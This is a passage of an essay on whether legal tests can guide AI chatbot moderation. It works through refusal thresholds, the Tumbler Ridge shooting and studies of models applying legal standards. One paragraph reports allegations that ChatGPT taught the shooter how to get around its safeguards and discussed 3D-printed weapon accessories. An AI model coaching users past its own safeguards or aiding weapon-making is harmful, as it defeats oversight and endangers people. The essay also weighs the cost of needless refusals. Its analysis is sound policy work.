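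6. Suspend the account, if the reviewer finds no plausible innocent explanation, such as a crime novel he has been writing for weeks.
7. Tell the police, if he seems likely to drug his father soon.

The list runs roughly from the mildest response to the most serious, but the system doesn't have to try them in order. If the son writes that his father has already swallowed the tablets and is barely breathing, the system should tell him to call an ambulance immediately, and the company should not wait for him to break another rule.

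The evidence needed for a step depends on both the harm it would do to an innocent user and the harm it could prevent, so each step does not always need stronger evidence than the one before. If *c* is the harm of taking a step against an innocent user, *b* is the harm it prevents when the suspicion is correct, and *p* is the probability that the suspicion is correct, the step is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). The values below are invented for illustration.

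| Step | Harm to an innocent user (*c*) | Harm prevented (*b*) | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Refuse | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Report a possible theft | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Report a possible mass killing | 500 | 50,000 | 1% |

Suspension needs strong evidence because it cuts the user off from the whole service but does little to prevent harm, since a determined person can open another account or use another chatbot. The 1995 rule is appropriate because suspension also penalizes what someone has already typed. The reviewer should write down the innocent explanations and say why each one fails.

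Neither German rule works well for a report to the police. A report is meant to prevent harm, not to punish, but nobody can safely wait for a possible killer to clarify what they meant. A company that waits until it has ruled out every innocent reading will sometimes report too late.

At a 1% threshold, however, officers would visit 99 harmless people for each dangerous one, and some visits could go badly. The benefit is also smaller if the police can't do much with the information. These problems raise the threshold, but probably not to 50% when many lives are at stake.

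### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral to the police. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reported that OpenAI had flagged the account for misuse in "furtherance of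 violent activities". ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed whether to alert the authorities.

A violent scenario may be fiction, fantasy or preparation. The great majority of people who write one never attack anyone, so a scenario alone would rarely justify a report, even if the threshold were only a few percent chance of an attack. A scenario combined with a real school, a weapon or a grievance against particular people could easily justify one. Without the conversations, it is hard to tell which of these the reviewers saw in June.

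O'Leary's letter shows that the threshold mattered. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police. This is an improvement, since people planning violence have no reason to give a chatbot all three details. But O'Leary did not estimate how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer, so the change is hard to judge.

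She also wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", probably before the attack. If the new criteria were in use by then, nobody seems to have applied them to this account. A company that lowers its threshold should review the serious cases it recently closed under the old one.

The ban achieved little, because the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered after her name became public. Closing an account removes one source of information about a worrying user and may give the false impression that somebody has dealt with the problem. When reviewers are seriously considering a referral, they should at least check whether the person comes back. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds, and a direct contact for Canadian police.

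Later reports suggest that the milder steps failed too. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says a journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes its advice: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT also discussed how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If these accounts are right, ChatGPT should have refused, whatever the reviewers decided about the police.

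OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that other lawsuits allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to contact the police, which OpenAI denies. No threshold will work if people responsible for a company's public image can override it, so reviewers without that responsibility should make the decision.

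### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

A moderator can often tell that a request has two readings but not which one is right. It can send the request back for rewording, which is an advantage over a libel judge, who cannot have a newspaper article reworded before anyone reads it.

The standard in *Stolpe* suits a moderator better than the single reader of English law. It is whether a considerable number of reasonable people would understand the words differently, which a company can measure. The company could show a message to 20 people and ask each what it means. If 14 see a joke and six see a threat, it should record that split, not just the majority's answer. In Mishra and colleagues' data, the 78 pairs that only one of the two annotators marked as harmful would be a good place to look for ambiguous cases.

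Reviewers will still disagree about which readings are realistic, as the judges did in *Tuite*. In July 2025, a Berlin trial court acquitted a protester who had chanted "From the river to the sea", partly because the context was ambiguous, according to Kammergericht Berlin's *3 ORs 50/25* (2026). Five months later, another Berlin court, Landgericht Berlin I, treated the slogan as a Hamas symbol in *502 KLs 13/25* (2025), though that defendant had also posted pictures of armed fighters. Written reasons make it easier for a second reviewer to find the mistake, though they don't prevent such disagreements.

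Asking too often is a fairly minor error, but honest users get tired of explaining themselves, and dishonest ones learn which explanation works. If "his doctor prescribed it" were enough to get a dose for the father's dinner, people would soon be sharing that sentence online. The partial answer is safer because it sends the son to the doctor or pharmacist, who can check whether there is a prescription.

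## The argument for borrowing legal tests, and the objections to it

A judge can order a son to produce his father's prescription, but a chatbot can only ask whether there is one. Differences like this matter for the whole idea of borrowing legal tests, which rests on four premises:

1. Some exchanges are harmful only because of how the prompt, the output and earlier turns combine.
2. Courts have reasoned tests for such combinations.
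3. The facts those tests need appear in the conversation.
4. A test made for deciding who is liable also suits deciding what a system should generate.

If all four premises are true, a company would do better to use the courts' tests than to invent its own. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a general case for designing AI systems around legal rules, principles and methods, partly because law helps specify what behavior is appropriate in a given context. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law already provides the tools for analyzing what language models write. But these are tools for deciding whether a company is liable, for instance because it released a defectively designed product, so the argument supports the premise about reasoned tests much more than the premise about generation.

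The safest premise is that combinations can be harmful. A system that writes Alan Pryce's biography or the text to Anna has helped to prepare the harm, even though nobody has suffered yet. In the exchange about Daniel Marsh, the user has already received the accusation.

But these examples don't show how common such exchanges are. The rarer they are, the higher the ratio of harmless to harmful exchanges that a test will stop.

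### Are the courts' tests too vague?

Judges split six to five over the anti-abortion posters and five to four over Ginzburg. According to one dissenter, Ginzburg could not have known he was committing a crime. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, estimate that federal appeals courts have issued about 13,000 two-to-one decisions since 1950 that are suitable for their study, which excludes very short and very long ones. If trained judges with full evidence can't agree on what a standard requires, it may seem pointless to give that standard to a classifier.

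Appeal cases make the problem look worse than it is, though, because people seldom pay lawyers to argue easy ones.

The principles that companies write for themselves can also be vaguer than legal terms such as "harassment". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. They asked five openly available models whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

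He and colleagues then told the models how to interpret the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using methods that courts apply to statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly. This generally made the models more consistent, although the best method depended on the rule.

Another remedy is to split a vague test into smaller questions. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) found that even people without legal training could label posts consistently this way. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) applied the same method to the German crime of incitement to hatred, using language models. A post meets the definition of that crime only if it attacks someone in a prohibited way, the target belongs to a protected group, and the attack could disturb the public peace. A model answered yes or no to each part, and an ordinary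 program combined the answers.

When the models judged each post as a whole, only 34–49% of the posts they flagged were criminal. When they answered separate questions instead, 80–86% were, and the models still caught 82–89% of the criminal posts. Von Cossel works for the firm behind the method, so an outside test would be useful. The separate questions can also be vague, since someone still has to decide what could disturb the public peace, but reviewers who disagree can at least find out which question they disagree about.

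### How consistently models apply legal standards

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that GPT-5 followed the law far more reliably than federal judges did. They gave it a case that other researchers had already tested on 61 US judges. A woman injured in a car accident was entitled to $750,000 under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In some versions, the judge had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, the judge had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.

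GPT-5 picked the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

However, the experiment's designers gave even the looser standard one right answer, the state where both people lived. The judges applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%, and Posner and Saran think some may have departed from the law because they wanted a badly injured woman to receive full compensation. In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes case and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy influenced 31 federal judges.

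Models did much worse on questions that had divided real judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme turned 500 two-to-one appeals decisions into short summaries with the best arguments for each side. They put every question to each model 20 times, with settings that should have made the answers as repeatable as possible. The models still sometimes named different winners:

| Model | Questions on which the winner changed at least once |
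|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% |

A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound reasoning in them. The models had just weighed the arguments differently.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier. But a question with one right answer can't show that, so we can't infer much from GPT-5's perfect score about how it would handle the text to Anna if the user had mentioned only that the two used to date.

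A model can also be too consistent. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) surveyed 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount, which the study compared with the models' answers, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers broadly tracked the people's but usually varied much less. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as though the law had set a number.

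*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) is more optimistic. It replicated three studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced some surprising patterns in people's judgments, such as rating hidden fees as more enforceable than fair.

A model may therefore predict what most people think but give a poor estimate of how many disagree. If a company replaced a panel of 20 people with 20 runs of a model, every run might classify a message as a joke even though six of the people would have taken it as a threat. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about legal interpretation. A judge would normally compare the competing definitions and justify choosing one, while a model can present its choice as fact and leave out the alternatives.

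Patel and colleagues also found that the models tended to favor governments and companies. The median model would let the government hold an immigrant for 90 days before deportation, compared with 10 days for the median person. It would let an employer bar a former employee from joining a competitor for 12 months, while the median person would allow six. If this tendency carries over to moderation, a model might decide too soon that a tenant's letters about mold had become unreasonable.

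The study closest to ordinary moderation had the worst results. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) tested four openly available models on 3,263 German tweets, about 13% of which the dataset labeled as criminal insults or defamation. Even in their best setups, the models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal tweets. The most accurate model missed the fewest, but more than half of the tweets it flagged were lawful.

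More legal detail usually raised scores. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.440 when given just the numbers and titles of the relevant laws, but 0.716 when given labeled examples and up to six yes-or-no questions to work through. The maximum score is 1, and criminal and lawful tweets count equally. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such models to choose which posts a person should review, not to decide alone.

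### Written rules or past decisions?

Companies can put a legal test into a moderator's instructions as a written rule. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach. The model receives the policy itself, sometimes with examples, and the company can change it without retraining the model. English and American judges also rely heavily on precedent (earlier decisions in similar cases), and a moderator could do the same.

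Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, proposed an early version for both people and language models:

1. Find past decisions about similar material.
2. Mark the ones that are similar in the ways that matter.
3. Decide the new case according to those precedents.

One study compared precedents with written guidelines in three Reddit communities, where the task was to keep or remove comments, and in two groups of people who rated how toxic posts were. Precedents produced more accurate decisions in four of the five groups, by 16.0–23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8–32.9 for models. The exception was a Reddit community with unusually tolerant moderators.

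The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the precedents, without having to follow them. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on written guidelines. For people, then, the improvement depended on making the precedents binding.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, has developed this idea further. For each new post, its system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000. The label of each one that is similar enough counts as a vote, and if none is, a person decides. When the company changes its policy, it relabels the old cases without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts that set men and women against each other, including 10,000 whose correct label changed with the policy. In its best categories,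 about 87% of its labels were right and it found about 90% of the posts it should have.

Other recent results are mixed. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Past decisions generally improved one model, but often changed how many posts the other flagged without making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. In Gnadt and colleagues' tests, examples similar to the new tweet were barely more useful than random ones, and a fixed set of well-chosen examples was better than either. The examples were not binding, which may partly explain these results.

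Precedent is harder to use when harm exists only in context. A system that looks for similar wording will treat "I saw you got home safely" from a friend and from a violent former husband as almost the same case, although the verdicts should be opposite. For such messages, the library of past cases has to record the facts that decided each case, such as whether the recipient had asked the sender to stop. Xiaohongshu's system comes closer to this by first summarizing each post's claim, topic and most suspicious phrases, but those categories suit public posts better than private messages.

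A company can use a written legal test to decide which facts to record, and moderators can use past decisions as a guide when the test doesn't settle a particular combination of facts. The company also needs someone to correct bad precedents, because a mistaken label will otherwise keep producing mistakes.

### When the necessary facts are missing

A user can lie about being a journalist, or post a harmless biography under a damaging heading that they never mentioned to the chatbot. Information about whether a claim is true is often missing as well. The labeling scheme used by Gnadt and colleagues stops when a disparaging tweet makes a factual claim, because a court would need evidence from outside the tweet to decide whether the claim was true.

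Courts often lack facts too, but they have rules about who loses when that happens. Gnadt and colleagues had to label every tweet yes or no, so they counted the undecided ones as lawful, following the principle that doubt favors the accused. They add that a system could reasonably count them as unlawful if it only selects posts for human review.

A moderator can likewise have a default for each missing fact, based on the harm a mistake would do. If it can't tell whether the police arrested Daniel Marsh, it should leave out his name. If it doesn't know how a user and Anna are related, it should write the greeting, since most people who ask for one are friends.

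Defaults let a company reach a decision, but they don't make it accurate. They also don't help when a user hides the heading, which makes the premise that the facts appear in the conversation only partly true. A company can reasonably rely on that premise when users reveal their purpose to get a better answer, but not when they have a reason to conceal their purpose.

### A judge and a newspaper's lawyer

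Courts and moderators also work under very different conditions.

| | Court | AI moderator |
|---|---|---|
| When it decides | Usually after somebody has spoken or acted | Before the user receives the answer, or while the system writes it |
| Whom it hears | Both sides and their witnesses | Only the user |
| How people can check its decisions | Published reasons and appeals | Often just a refusal on one user's screen |
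| What it can stop | What the law prohibits | Anything the company prefers not to produce |
| How many cases it handles | Few enough to hear each one | Possibly millions a day |

These are good reasons to doubt that a test for liability also works for deciding what to generate. The best reply is that people already apply such tests before publication. A newspaper's lawyer reads a risky article before it runs, in private and in a hurry, without hearing from the person it accuses. The lawyer may cut a lawful sentence because defending it would cost too much. A moderator's job is much closer to the lawyer's than to a judge's.

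A lawyer reviewing a reporter's article can call the reporter and ask to see the documents, and the reporter can argue back. A chatbot's user may not even know which sentence caused the refusal. The chatbot could also repeat the same mistake in a million conversations by the next morning, far more than a lawyer could review. He et al. point out that AI companies lack much of what keeps legal interpretation consistent, including appeals and a record of why lawmakers chose a rule's wording. A company could partly make up for this by letting users challenge refusals and by publishing anonymized decisions with the reasons for them.

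Liability can also be a poor guide to what a moderator should have done. The *Daily Mirror* lost to Mrs. Cassidy because of a marriage it knew nothing about. Courts may have good reasons to make the publisher bear that loss, but a moderator can't act on a fact it doesn't know.

Conversely, much lawful material is still unsuitable for a chatbot to produce. Suppose a 15-year-old asks for a cruel poem about a classmate's weight, to read at lunch. A chatbot should refuse to write it, even though reading it aloud once may not be a crime or a course of conduct, and an insult that states no facts isn't defamatory under American law.

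Legal tests are therefore more useful for identifying which circumstances a moderator should consider than for deciding where to draw the line. That leaves companies a good deal of freedom, which they can misuse. If the few most popular chatbots all refuse to discuss a lawful subject, many people will find it harder to learn about, even though no court has restricted it.

A company that borrows several tests must also decide which one prevails when they conflict. Legal systems have hierarchies for this. In the US, for example, federal law overrides state law. He et al. found that lists of AI principles often contain conflicting instructions, such as to be as helpful as possible and to avoid risk, but no way to choose between them.

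### A grudge and a garbage day

Suppose a man writes: "My neighbor reported me to the city and she's going to regret it. What day do they collect the garbage on Mill Lane?" The answer is Tuesday, and it's printed on a leaflet the city sends to every house on the street.

The British courts' approach to terrorist information would allow the answer, because collection days are useful to people in general and he needs no excuse for asking. The pandering rule would allow it too, since tone counts only when an output is borderline, and "Tuesday" isn't. But a test of purpose weighs against answering, because he seems to want to harm a particular person and the question may be part of his plan.

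Because the user can find the day on the leaflet, a refusal prevents very little harm, perhaps 0.5 on the invented scale used for the son with the sleepless father. It also does little harm to an honest user, perhaps 2, mostly by treating him as a suspect. Under the formula for deciding when a refusal is worthwhile, the moderator would have to be at least 80% sure that the user meant harm, compared with 25% in the earlier example. An angry remark about a neighbor gives far less certainty than that, because most people who say such things go on to do nothing or write a complaint.

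The system should tell him the day. It could add that he can probably contest the report, or ask what he means by "regret". If he then asks what he could hide in her garbage to get her fined, it should refuse, because the answer would help him do it.

This conflict weakens the assumption that a test for legal liability is suited to deciding what an AI may generate. A criminal court can treat a trivial act as important because it is judging the defendant, and the act helps prove what he intended. A moderator deciding whether to release one word should mainly consider what difference that word would make.

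### Six questions from a live-in caregiver

Now suppose a woman who looks after Ruth, aged 84, sends these requests over a month:

1. What meals are easy for an 84-year-old to chew?
2. How does a power of attorney (authority to manage another person's affairs) work?
3. Please write a kind note telling Ruth's niece that Ruth is too tired for visitors this month.
4. How do I have Ruth's mail redirected to my address?
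5. How do I set up online banking for someone who doesn't use a computer?
6. What does it cost to transfer a house as a gift?

Each request is ordinary, and a moderator that checks exchanges separately would allow all six. Together, they could come from someone cutting Ruth off from her family and taking control of her money and home, or equally from a devoted caregiver whose employer is frail, bad with paperwork and grateful.

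A course-of-conduct test supports stepping in, because the requests concern one person within a short time and a single plan would connect most of them. Illinois's rule about innocent readings supports answering, because the innocent reading is reasonable and nothing in the conversation rules it out. Counting each request as a separate clue would overstate the danger, since caring for an old woman explains nearly all of them.

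The German approach in *Stolpe* suggests asking for clarification, but an honest caregiver and a dishonest one would both say "Ruth wants me to have the house." This casts doubt on the premise that the necessary facts appear in the conversation. The most important fact is what Ruth wants, and a court could ask her, but she has written nothing in the conversation.

The system can't, but it can direct the caregiver to somebody who will. It should explain in general terms what a transfer costs and say that Ruth needs her own lawyer, who should meet her alone. This is ordinary good advice, and giving it accuses nobody. An honest caregiver would want Ruth to have a lawyer, because that protects the caregiver if the niece later challenges the gift. A dishonest one may ignore the advice, but she would have learned little that a bank or a government website doesn't explain.

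If she next asks for a letter in Ruth's name giving her the house, the system should refuse and repeat the advice about the lawyer. It can't take back the note to the niece, which it had no good reason to refuse at the third turn.
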